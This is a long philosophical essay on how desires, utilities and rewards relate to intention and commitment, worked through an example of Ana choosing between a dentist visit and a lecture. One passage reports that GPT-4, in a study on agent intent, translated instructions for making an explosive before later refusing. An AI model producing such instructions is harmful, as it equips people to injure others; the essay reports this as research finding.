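Some logicians of desire try to add less. They treat each desire as a gain in utility if the agent fulfils it, a loss if she violates it, or both, and add up the gains and losses to get her preferences. For an unconditional desire, a gain and a loss of the same size lead to the same choices, because the resulting utilities differ only by a constant. For a conditional desire, the choices can differ. Suppose a visit to the dentist is otherwise worth 7 to Ana, and the lecture she could attend instead is worth 8. She also desires, by 2 points, to have something to read *if* she goes to the dentist, and the waiting room is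 full of magazines. If fulfilling this desire is a gain, the visit is worth 9 and she should go to the dentist. If violating it is a loss, the visit is still worth 7 and she should go to the lecture. Treating the desire as a gain also gives her a reason to bring about its condition, which seems wrong for someone who merely wants to avoid being bored at the dentist.

### Different utilities from the same goals

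McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, derive the numbers from the stated preferences alone. Their method takes a consistent, finite set of ceteris paribus preferences over true-or-false features. It draws a graph with a node for every combination of features and an arrow from one combination to another whenever some statement ranks the first above the second. They then define four utility functions, including these three:

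- The *minimizing* function gives each node the length of the longest path leading out of it.
- The *descendant* function gives it the number of other nodes that can be reached from it.
- A *topological-sort* function puts all the nodes in a single line that respects every arrow, and numbers them along that line.

Each function assigns a higher number to the preferred outcome whenever the stated preferences determine one. Otherwise, the functions may order the outcomes in any way.

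Ana's three ceteris paribus goals are the repair, the lecture and the absence of pain. Each arrow in her graph leads from a world to an otherwise identical one that fulfils one fewer goal. The table compares her own utilities with those given by the minimizing function, the descendant function and two topological sorts.

| Option | Ana's own utilities | Minimizing | Descendant | First sort | Second sort |
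|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Lecture | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Home | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All five columns fit her three goals. Her best option is the dentist in two of them and the lecture in the other three. In the last column, even staying at home is better for her than seeing the dentist.

More information about Ana's preferences would help, but perhaps not much. If we add that she prefers the repair to the lecture, other things being equal, the dentist and the lecture tie at 2 under the minimizing function. Under the descendant function the lecture still scores higher, 3 to 2, because the new statement holds the pain fixed, while the options she is actually choosing between differ in pain.

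The first sort orders all eight worlds exactly as Ana does, but its numbers are only ordinal. It assigns 0 to pain without repair, so if Ana used its numbers, she would go to the dentist whenever the treatment had more than a 0.75 chance of working, rather than more than a 0.9 chance.

McGeachie and Doyle claim only to construct a function that fits the statements, so none of this is a mistake on their part. An engineer who needs some consistent ranking may be happy with any function that does. But because more than one function fits, Ana's goals don't determine her utilities.

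### Goals as reward

The constructions so far assign numbers to complete outcomes. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from experience to collect as much reward as possible, requires a number for every step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed what is called the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a reward.

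Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, test a precise version of it. They consider a designer who wants to convey a task to a learning agent through a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current step. A *policy* assigns an action to every state. The designer can specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

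One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. We can turn this into a problem for Ana. She has Monday and Tuesday afternoon free, and on each she can go to a dentist or to a lecture. She wants to do one of each, in either order. Suppose that the state records only which day it is. Write D₁ and L₁ for the rewards for the dentist and the lecture on Monday, and D₂ and L₂ for the rewards on Tuesday. Then:

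(D₁ + L₂) + (L₁ + D₂) = (D₁ + D₂) + (L₁ + L₂)

The left-hand side is the sum of the totals for her two acceptable plans, and the right-hand side is the sum for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable plans had higher totals than both unacceptable ones, the left-hand side would be greater. So no choice of the four rewards expresses what she wants.

Ana's wish is coherent. It satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and a utility of 1 for each acceptable pair of afternoons and 0 for every other pair represents it exactly. The difficulty comes from dividing that utility between days without recording what she did before. If Tuesday's state recorded Monday's choice, we could reward her on Tuesday for doing the other thing. The same difficulty arises for a program that may pick any direction across a grid but must then keep to it, if its state records only its position.

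Reward functions also fail to distinguish between policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. Suppose the designer wants Ana to accept an anaesthetic if the dentist offers one, but the dentist never offers one. A policy of accepting and a policy of refusing then lead to the same events and the same total reward, so no reward function can make the policy of accepting better.

Such failures aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every condition they tested, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets were less likely to have a suitable reward when their policies were less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But some tasks that have a suitable reward in each of several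 environments have no single reward that works in all of them.

### When a reward exists

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions for preferences over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The first four conditions are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied here to lotteries over histories. These already guarantee a utility function u, and we could define the reward for a step as how much it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on the whole history.

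To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t·A be the result of putting a step t before A. In terms of utility, the condition is that for every t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

An earlier step may thus reduce the difference between two possible futures, or remove it, but may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if a reward r and a discount γ exist for which the utility of a history builds up one step at a time:

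u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Ana's preferences about her two afternoons violate the fifth condition. If she sees the dentist on Monday, she prefers the lecture on Tuesday, and if she hears the lecture on Monday, she prefers the dentist on Tuesday. Whichever she would prefer considering Tuesday alone, one of the two Monday activities reverses that preference. The anaesthetic example fails earlier, because Bowling and colleagues compare policies only by the histories they produce.

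Limits on what an agent will accept can violate independence, one of the first four conditions. Suppose Ana wants to maximise expected utility but won't accept more than an even chance of pain. With the original numbers, she ranks the lecture (6) above the dentist (7), because the dentist is certain to cause pain. Then suppose a coin toss decides whether she carries out her choice or stays at home. The lecture is now worth 3 and the dentist 3.5, and the chance of pain at the dentist is one half, so she ranks the dentist higher. This reversal violates independence, because the coin toss adds the same chance of staying at home to both options. Bowling and colleagues give a similar case for programs that maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit, and show that such goals can also violate continuity.

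One could conclude that these aren't rational goals, or that the conditions are too strict. Either way, the theorem doesn't settle whether goals reduce to preferences, because Bowling and colleagues assume that a preference relation can express all of an agent's goals. They prove under what conditions we can write such a relation as a reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a single or a multidimensional reward to pick out a given set of acceptable policies, and shows that a suitable multidimensional reward always exists if the policies involve no randomness. For Ana, one reward could count visits to the dentist and another could count lectures, and a plan would be acceptable if neither total was zero. But Bowling and colleagues point out that gaining this extra expressiveness means violating at least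 one of their conditions. With two totals, Ana can say which plans are acceptable without saying how many lectures a visit to the dentist is worth.

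## Telling the intended from the foreseen by preference

We can work out from Ana's utilities that she should go to the dentist, but not yet what she is going there to achieve, because every outcome she can bring about includes both the repair and the pain, or neither. The logics of chosen worlds and selected wishes kept the pain out of her goals only because of a chance telephone call or because the theorist already knew that she wasn't after it. Some computer scientists have since tried to identify what an agent intends from the agent's own preferences by adding a causal model, which represents what depends on what.

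### Two bombers

Philosophers often approach the distinction through a pair of wartime cases. In Bratman's version, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, two pilots want to weaken Enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in order to terrorize the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that this will kill the children in the school next door. He has worried about their deaths and decided that destroying the plant outweighs them. On the common-sense view, only Terror Bomber intends the deaths. According to the principle of double effect, that difference can make Strategic Bomber's attack permissible and Terror Bomber's impermissible, but Bratman was more interested in the psychology.

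*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists his three marks of an intended effect: the agent looks for a way to achieve it, rules out plans that conflict with it, and tracks whether she is succeeding. Ana's pain lacked these marks. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full. He can't also adopt a plan that would empty it beforehand, and if the children move to another building, he changes his target. Strategic Bomber does none of this, and if the school closes for the day, he is relieved.

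These marks concern how the pilots plan, and the pilots' preferences need not differ. Both may regret the deaths equally and want equally to win. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the story also doesn't specify their causal beliefs. If both believe that killing the children would help to win the war, why does only one of them set out to do it? Anyone applying a causal model has to first settle what each pilot believes.

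### Holding an effect fixed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an effect when she would no longer prefer her act to the alternatives if that effect were going to happen whatever she did.

Their definition needs a probability distribution over causal models, a utility for every complete outcome, and a *reference set*, REF(a), of alternatives to the act a. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of a, and EU(a′, Xₐ) for the expected utility of doing a′ instead while the effects in the set X stay as a would have made them. The agent intends to influence an effect by doing a if and only if the effect belongs to some set X for which:

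1. EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, Xₐ) for at least one a′ in REF(a).
2. EU(a) > EU(a′, Yₐ) for every a′ in REF(a) and every set Y that contains some but not all of X, or nothing.

By the first condition, fixing X removes her reason to prefer a. By the second, nothing in X is superfluous.

Suppose Ana compares the dentist visit, worth 7, with the lecture. In her causal model, the visit leads to treatment, which causes both the repair and the pain.

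| What we hold fixed | Value of the lecture | Does she still prefer the dentist at 7? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | Yes | – |
| Repair | 16 | No | Yes |
| Treatment | 13 | No | Yes |
| Pain | 3 | Yes | No |
| Missing the lecture | 0 | Yes | No |
| The sunset | 6 | Yes | No |

These answers are right, and no one has to mark the repair as her purpose to get them. Treatment counts as intended because guaranteeing it also guarantees the repair, while guaranteeing the pain leaves her tooth as bad as before. The model therefore includes the "because of that" that Broome put into his account of means and ends and that the logics of chosen worlds lacked. It also handles the free toothbrush correctly. If the toothbrush is worth 1 to her, the visit is worth 8. Guaranteeing the toothbrush raises the lecture only to 7, while guaranteeing the repair alone is enough to make her stay away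 from the dentist, so the toothbrush is superfluous.

The second condition has to cover sets that leave out the effect we are asking about. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, restates it to cover only smaller sets that contain the effect. Read literally, this version would make Ana intend the pain. Fixing the pain alone doesn't change her mind, but fixing both the pain and the repair does, so the pair would be the smallest set that contains the pain and passes.

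The definition also works when success is uncertain, unlike Rao and Georgeff's translation of decision trees, which left Ana intending the pain but not the repair. If the treatment works with probability 0.95, the visit is worth 6.5. The lecture would be worth 15.5 if it gave her the same chance of a repair, and 3 if it gave her the pain instead. So she intends to influence whether her tooth is sound. Under a further clause, she intends to bring about the best value she thinks her act might produce, which here is a sound tooth. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need this clause for a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation, because the surgeon meant to influence whether the patient lived but didn't mean him to die. They admit that "hopes" is a better word than "intends" for long shots, such as buying a lottery ticket.

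All this relies on utilities for outcomes that the agent believes can't happen. The 16 in the table, for example, is the value of a painless repair together with the lecture. Ashton raises the problem using the example of a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance. It is unclear what a payout would be worth to him without an explosion. Ana's table gives a utility for all eight worlds, but if she found a repair without treatment so senseless that she gave it no value, fixing the repair would leave the lecture at 6. She would still intend the treatment, but no longer the repair it was for.

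### Several reasons at once

The definition refers to sets of effects because a single effect may not be enough to explain an act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Neither death meets the definition by itself, but the two together do, so he intends both.

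The test can also find too few reasons. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic at 1 and pays an overhead of 1 for any programme he supports. The first programme supports five schools and four clinics, for a total of 8, and the second supports two schools and five clinics, for a total of 6. He chooses the first. If the five schools were guaranteed whatever he chose, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch. If the four clinics were guaranteed instead, he would not switch. The test therefore implies that he intends to support only the schools, which seems wrong. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, worth 0, he would change his mind only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so the test counts both as intended.

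Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the reference set vary. It may contain the default action, what others expected the agent to do, or what society regards as the moral choice. These are sensible suggestions, but they don't come from the agent's preferences, so two observers who know everything about Daniel's utilities and beliefs can still disagree about what he intends.

Ties make the choice of reference set more important. If the lecture is also worth 7 and Ana goes to the dentist, the lecture is already as good as the visit with nothing fixed. Every non-empty set then violates the second condition, so she goes without intending any effect. If we compare the visit only with staying at home, she intends the repair again. The same thing happens when she acts against her preferences, say by giving in to temptation and going to the lecture when it is worth 6 and the dentist 7. Halpern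 and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended act to be at least as good as every alternative, so by their definition she doesn't go to the lecture intentionally, even though she looked up the room and bought a ticket.

Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, uses the opposite test, which blocks an effect instead of guaranteeing it. To learn whether people practise a sport to win medals, we could bar a random half of them from competitions and see whether they practise less. Compagno wants an experiment because the effects of an act normally occur together, so watching the act doesn't reveal which effects the agent wanted. His test works for Ana's tie. Without the repair, going to the dentist would be worth −3 and staying away 7, so she would stay away. Without the pain, going would be worth 10, so she would go. But blocking fails when the agent has two sufficient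 reasons. Ashton imagines that the owner of the plane has two insurance policies. If either one didn't pay out, he would still plant the bomb for the other, so the test would count neither payout as intended. Guaranteeing the payouts handles this case in the same way as Louis's bomb, provided the deaths don't trouble the owner too much.

A harder problem arises when an agent has two reasons to act. Suppose Strategic Bomber has values like Ana's, 10 for destroying the plant and −3 for the deaths, and shares Terror Bomber's belief that the deaths will demoralise Enemy. If he values the demoralisation at 2, flying is worth 9. He would stay at base if the plant's destruction, worth 10, were guaranteed, so by the preference test he doesn't intend the deaths. If he values the demoralisation at 5, flying is worth 12, and he would stay at base only if both the plant's destruction and the deaths were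 guaranteed. By the same test, he now intends both. Yet he may have planned the raid the same way in each case, with the plant as his target and no interest in when the school was full.

A defender can reply that a pilot who on balance welcomes the deaths would take any chance to make them more certain that had no downside, and so would show Bratman's marks of intention. That is true of someone who maximises utility at every step, but the pilot may have set out to destroy the plant and never made the deaths an aim. Davidson distinguished having a reason for an act from doing the act for that reason, and the definition identifies only the reasons that would have been strong enough to matter.

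### Effects too close to separate

Terror Bomber can argue that he needs the children only to seem dead until the war is over, an excuse that goes back to Jonathan Bennett. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked. McMahan (1994) notes that one can question whether even the terror bomber must intend to harm civilians. Philosophers call this the problem of *closeness*, because the deaths seem too close to what he intends for him to deny intending them.

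The excuse changes the causal diagram but leaves Terror Bomber's preferences the same. Suppose the bombs cause the deaths and the deaths cause the terror. If the deaths were guaranteed, he could stay at base, so he intends them. Now suppose the explosion separately causes the deaths and the appearance of death, and only the appearance causes the terror. If the deaths were guaranteed but nobody noticed them, he would still fly, so he doesn't intend them.

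Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in a version of the trolley problem. An agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. They suggest using a single variable when the agent can't imagine one without the other. But then what the agent intends depends on her imagination as well as her preferences, and almost any harm a pilot causes could count as unintended if his imagination is vivid enough.

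The problem arises in a harmless form when Ana's dentist drills out the decay, leaving a hole until he fills it. If we treat the hole as a separate effect that contributes nothing to the repair, she intends to be rid of the decay but not to have a hole. If "the decayed part is gone" and "there is a hole where it was" describe one event, we can't have one without the other, and she intends both. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) includes this second result in the side-effect problem, since it faults any logic in which intending one thing commits the agent to intending whatever is necessarily equivalent to it. Comparing utilities can't separate necessarily equivalent descriptions, because they are true in exactly the same outcomes.

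Criminal law deals with some of these excuses by not relying on purpose alone. In England and Wales, a jury may infer the intention needed for murder if death was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. Ashton formalises this *oblique* intent without using the agent's utilities. A side effect is obliquely intended if its probability exceeds some threshold, either given the act or given that the agent gets what she directly intends. Under the second condition, a bomber whose device has only a 1.5% chance of going off still obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, since they are certain to die if his plan succeeds. Ana also obliquely intends her pain by this standard. That may suit a court deciding whom to hold responsible, but it gives up the distinction between the intended and the foreseen that we wanted to explain.

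People's ordinary use of "intentional" doesn't follow the agent's preferences very closely either. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a study by Zucchelli and colleagues in which people rated harmful side effects 7.62 for intentionality on average and beneficial ones 4.47. A definition based on what the agent wants can't reproduce this gap if she was equally indifferent to both. Its defenders can cite Bratman's point that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do it.

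### One choice or a lasting intention

So far the definition concerns a single choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that Cohen and Levesque had to work so hard partly because they were dealing with plans over time and had to make sure that the agent stayed committed. Suppose the lecture's value to Ana rises to 8 while she is on the tram. If changing her plans would reduce that value by 2, the lecture is worth 6 to her and she still intends the repair. But if changing would take nothing away, and she keeps the appointment only because she doesn't reopen settled questions, the lecture is already better with no effect held fixed. By the definition, she is now travelling to the dentist without intending any effect, although she hasn't changed her mind since breakfast.

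Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, explicitly define the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. They object to the clause about the best possible outcome in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. In their example, a recommender system gains whenever a user keeps watching, and some users fall asleep with the app on. If sleep is the best outcome for the system, by that definition it intends users to watch only by falling asleep, even though it can't influence whether they fall asleep.

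Ward and colleagues therefore fix an outcome only in chosen *settings* (ways chance might turn out), and they also require the set of settings to contain nothing superfluous. They prove that an agent who intentionally causes an outcome must be an actual cause of it in her own causal model. This closes a gap in the earlier logics, which didn't require the agent to cause the outcome. It was enough for the outcome to follow her action, as when the sun set after Ana had locked her door.

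They also prove that an agent can intend an effect only if a causal path leads from her decision through the effect to something she values. This excludes the wear on the dentist's drill but not Ana's pain, which affects her utility, so excluding the pain still requires the numbers. *MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to a method of training agents on immediate reward and an overseer's approval. At each step, an agent trained this way has an incentive to control the present state but not later ones, whereas an ordinary learning agent has an incentive to control them all.

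When nobody knows an agent's utilities, Ward and colleagues test whether it intended an outcome by checking whether its behaviour changes once that outcome is guaranteed. The test agrees with their main definition if the agent would respond optimally to every such guarantee and would keep its original policy only where that was strictly better than the alternative. They apply it to programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. A program that had always found the coin at the right-hand end kept running there even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so it hadn't intended to get the coin.

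They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by changing one fact in a prompt and comparing the replies. They used three scenarios, showed a single exchange for each version, and did not report how many times they ran them. When told that someone might be having a heart attack, GPT-4 urged them to call for help. When told that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended aspirin instead, which suggests that it had intended them to get help. But it also translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user claimed to know them already. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have changed what the model understood or which goal it gave more weight. In either case, the new prompt changed more than the one outcome it was meant to change.

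*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts their definition but assesses intent in a system's design, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. This seems to move the intention from the agent to its designers, whose preferences would then be the ones to examine.

Ward and colleagues claim to capture commitment as well, because their agent chooses a whole policy and so settles its future decisions. But the choice of policy is the only decision they model, and nothing in their definition prevents Ana from choosing a different policy at noon. Two works from 2025 deal with time more directly. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an agent's behaviour an *intention quotient*, which is high when the agent makes an outcome nearly as likely as it can. The agent is committed if the quotient stays high until it has achieved the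 outcome or can no longer do so. Going to the dentist makes the pain as likely as possible, so Ana's quotient for pain is as high as her quotient for the repair and stays high for as long.

*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) reintroduces utility. An agent has a *utilitarian intention* to do something, with threshold u, if she does it in every future her plan allows where doing it has a utility of at least u. If Ana's threshold is 5, worse pain that reduced the visit's utility to 4 would release her from going. Unless we first subtract what she gives up by going, a lecture worth 60 would not release her, because the visit would still be worth 7. Ana also has a utilitarian intention to suffer the pain, whatever the threshold, because she suffers it in every future her plan allows.

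## Whether preference can account for commitment

Ana has decided to go to the dentist, which is worth 7 to her, rather than to a lecture worth 6. She is already on the tram when a change of speaker raises the lecture's value to 7.5. If she maximises utility, she should get off and turn round. If she is committed to the dentist, presumably she shouldn't, at least not for half a point. Her case is a small test of whether decision theory can account for agents who commit themselves by forming intentions, which is the question van Hees and Roy (2007) ask.

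The claim that commitment is nothing beyond preference and belief could mean that Ana's preferences and beliefs explain why it is rational for her to stay on the tram. It could also mean that being committed consists in having certain preferences and beliefs. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. People keep a diary only because it helps them get what they want, but the diary is still something more than their wants.

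### What reconsidering costs

Reconsidering isn't free. If it costs Ana 1 point, switching would get her only 6.5, so she does better to stay on the tram.

This calculation assumes that Ana knows what the lecture is now worth, but she would normally have to reconsider to find that out. Suppose she has heard only that the speaker has changed. She thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the lecture is now worth 15, and that otherwise it is still worth 6. Thinking again would gain her 8 in the first case and nothing in the second. The expected gain is 0.8, which is less than the cost. If the chance were 0.2, the expected gain would be 1.6 and she should think again. In general, she should reconsider if and only if

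p × g > c

where p is the chance that thinking again would change her mind, g is the average gain if it did, and c is the cost. This rule uses only her beliefs and utilities, and it makes her fairly stable. It also makes her more stable as the day goes on. Bratman points out that an intention becomes enmeshed with an agent's other plans. By noon Ana has arranged to meet a friend next door to the surgery, so changing her mind costs more than it did at breakfast.

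Applying the rule takes thought too, which is why Bratman relies on habits of reconsideration. A steady habit also has benefits other than saving thought. If Ana's friend knows she rarely reopens such questions, he will be more willing to arrange lunch with her. Someone starting a book can justify the early sacrifices more easily if she knows she won't treat every piece of news as an excuse to give up.

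A preference theorist can accept all of this, because the benefits consist in people getting what they want. Bratman also thinks that Ana must reconsider, whatever her habits, if it is obvious to her that switching is worth the trouble and she has no special reason to distrust her judgment. Suppose the friend tells her, correctly, that the lecture is half a point better, that he has a seat for her, and that another patient would be glad to take her appointment. She has nothing left to work out and loses nothing by switching, so Bratman's planner would get off the tram, just as the maximiser would.

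On a stronger view, an intention binds the agent regardless of any benefit. Bratman suspects that this view leads to *bootstrapping*. If deciding to go to the dentist gave Ana a further reason to go, she could make a foolish plan reasonable just by deciding on it. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks why the agent's perspective when she acts shouldn't settle what is rational for her then, and he finds Bratman's answer unsatisfactory. His own answer is that someone who intends to do something expects her later self to be "swept along" by the action's part in a story. That could well explain why Ana stays on the tram, but being swept along is not obviously a reason to stay.

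### Bold and cautious agents

Computer scientists have measured the value of stability in a simulation called Tileworld. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated robot and a changing environment, both adjustable. They expected the best way of dividing time between thinking and acting to depend on the environment. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity.

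Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, repeated the comparison and added an *adaptive* agent, which decides for itself when to reconsider. A single agent moves around a grid 20 squares across and scores 10 points for each hole it reaches. Holes appear and disappear while it moves, and whenever it deliberates it chooses the nearest hole. Schut and Wooldridge varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 steps. They did 25 runs of 15,000 steps each, and measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

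The adaptive agent divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes it estimates have appeared since it last deliberated. If the hole it is heading for is nearer than the result, it keeps going. Otherwise, it deliberates again. For example, if the average distance is 10 and it estimates that two holes have appeared, it keeps going only if its hole is less than 5 steps away.

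When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took 4 steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most, because it made a new plan after every move. The adaptive agent was then about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

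The bold agent's advantage in slow worlds can't have come from saving time on planning, because planning took no time. Perhaps an agent that turns towards every nearer hole leaves others behind and has to walk back for them. If so, keeping to a plan benefits even an agent that can think instantly.

The adaptive agent became less committed as its world changed faster, as expected. It also became less committed as planning took longer, which is surprising because slower planning should make an agent reconsider less. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so the agent benefits from planning again sooner. But the agent's rule counts new holes and leaves out planning time, so this result may not show the best policy.

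Tileworld is much simpler than Ana's afternoon. All the holes are worth the same, and Schut and Wooldridge told the adaptive agent how quickly new ones would appear. Still, their results support the claim that preferences and beliefs explain when commitment is rational. An agent that wants only points should keep to its plan when the world changes slowly and reconsider more often when it changes fast. But the results don't support the claim that commitment consists of preferences and beliefs. A bold agent and a cautious one can want the same thing and have the same information, yet the bold one will walk past a new hole that the cautious one turns towards.

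An agent also needs a way to tell when it should reconsider. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani argues that this check must take less effort than deliberation, or there would be no point in having it. It must therefore also be an imperfect guide to what the agent would decide. He proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some single respect, one the agent can assess with almost no effort. Ana could consider only how famous the speaker is. If a Nobel laureate takes over, she thinks again, without first working out what the lecture is worth to her overall.

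### Equally good options

If the lecture is worth 7, Ana's preferences require her to decide on something, since dithering until the evening would leave her with 0, but they don't determine which option she should take. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* divides a choice into two steps. The agent first identifies the options that are good enough to choose, and if there are several, she picks one arbitrarily. A preference theorist can say that preference explains the first step and that the second has no rational explanation, because neither option is better supported.

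Why people stick with an option after picking it is harder to explain. If Ana sets off for the dentist, the wasted time is the only reason her utilities give her not to turn round, and then turn round again. In practice the tie soon ends, because after ten minutes on the tram she is closer to the surgery and going on takes less effort. But people seem to persist even when circumstances change to favour the other option.

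Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested this with games in which players steered a figure on a map to one of two equally desirable restaurants. They told the players to finish in as few steps as possible and didn't mention commitment. In four experiments they compared people with a model that always maximised expected utility, and found three differences:

- People kept heading for their original destination after an unexpected drift had made it the worse choice.
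- They avoided paths that would have left several futures open.
- They committed themselves to a distant goal before they had reached a nearer one.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that intention is a distinct state of mind. The players certainly weren't just minimising steps. However, the model leaves out the effort of making decisions, which the players couldn't avoid. Cheng and colleagues themselves suggest that commitment may save computation, and a maximiser that took this effort into account might also keep its destination and avoid paths that would force it to choose again.

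Commitment becomes more important when an agent can't rank her options at all. Ana's numbers aside, she might find the dentist and the lecture too different to compare. A free toothbrush at the dentist's would break a tie, but if the options are incomparable, she can prefer the dentist with a toothbrush to the dentist without one and still be unable to rank either against the lecture. Wedgwood uses Broome's example of a choice between a career in the army and one in the church, where 500 dollars more for the army doesn't settle the question.

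Now suppose Ana has an appointment that includes a toothbrush. She exchanges it for a ticket to the lecture, and later exchanges the ticket for an appointment without a toothbrush. She never accepted anything she considered worse than what she was giving up, but she has lost a toothbrush and gained nothing. She could have prevented this by sticking to her first choice, or by refusing any exchange that left her with something worse than an option she had already given up. Her preferences justify either policy, since she likes toothbrushes, but she can't follow either by consulting only her present preferences, because what she may do now depends on what she chose earlier.

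### The toxin puzzle

So far commitment has helped Ana get what she wants. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case in which an agent would benefit from having an intention but not from carrying it out. In Ana's version, a billionaire shows her a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she does. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in her account hours earlier, and she is free to change her mind. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink.

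Suppose the illness is worth −3 to her, like the pain of treatment, and the money is worth 100. If she has the money tomorrow afternoon, she gets 97 by drinking and 100 by not drinking. If she doesn't have it, she gets −3 by drinking and 0 by not drinking. Since she will be 3 points better off not drinking in either case, she expects not to drink, and so she can't intend to.

Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for *acting*. Ana has strong reasons to intend to drink but no reason to drink, and she cannot intend whatever she likes, just as she cannot believe whatever she likes. So even a very strong preference for having an intention may not produce one.

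*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* considers a general form of this diagnosis, on which an agent can form an intention by deliberating only if she considers reasons for the act itself. Several philosophers have objected that people sometimes rationally form intentions for what Bratman calls autonomous benefits, which come from having the intention rather than carrying it out. When the dentist and the lecture tie, for example, Ana may decide before lunch partly to stop worrying. But she also has good reasons to go to the dentist, whereas she has no reason to drink the toxin.

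There are three main proposals for what an agent should do in cases like this. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want to do later and makes only plans she will then be willing to carry out. If Ana is sophisticated, she predicts that she won't drink, so she forms no intention and gets nothing.

Edward McClennen recommends *resolute* choice. In his version of the puzzle, the machine also tests whether the agent has the capacity to carry out her plan. A resolute chooser forms the intention and then drinks, because she follows a general policy of sticking to her plans, and that policy makes her better off. She gets 97. McClennen argues that Bratman should agree, since Bratman values plans for the coordination they make possible, and Ana tonight has to coordinate with Ana tomorrow. David Gauthier proposes a similar test, which Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*.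 According to Gauthier, it is rational to make a commitment and act on it if the agent expects her life to go better than if she had made no commitment. Ana passes this test, since she gets 97 by committing herself and drinking, and 0 without a commitment.

Bratman rejects this answer. When the afternoon comes, it will be obvious to Ana that drinking can only make her worse off, and in his view a habit of not reconsidering doesn't apply to obvious cases. Drinking out of loyalty to a useful policy would be the rule-worship that Smart criticized. McClennen can reply that refusing to follow the policy has lost Ana a million dollars. Bratman holds that a reflective agent needs a justification for each act as well as for her policies, and that the million can't justify drinking because by then she either has it or doesn't. He does think resolute choice may suit an artificial planner. Its designers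 can build in whichever policy has the best results, because they don't have to decide whether to drink.

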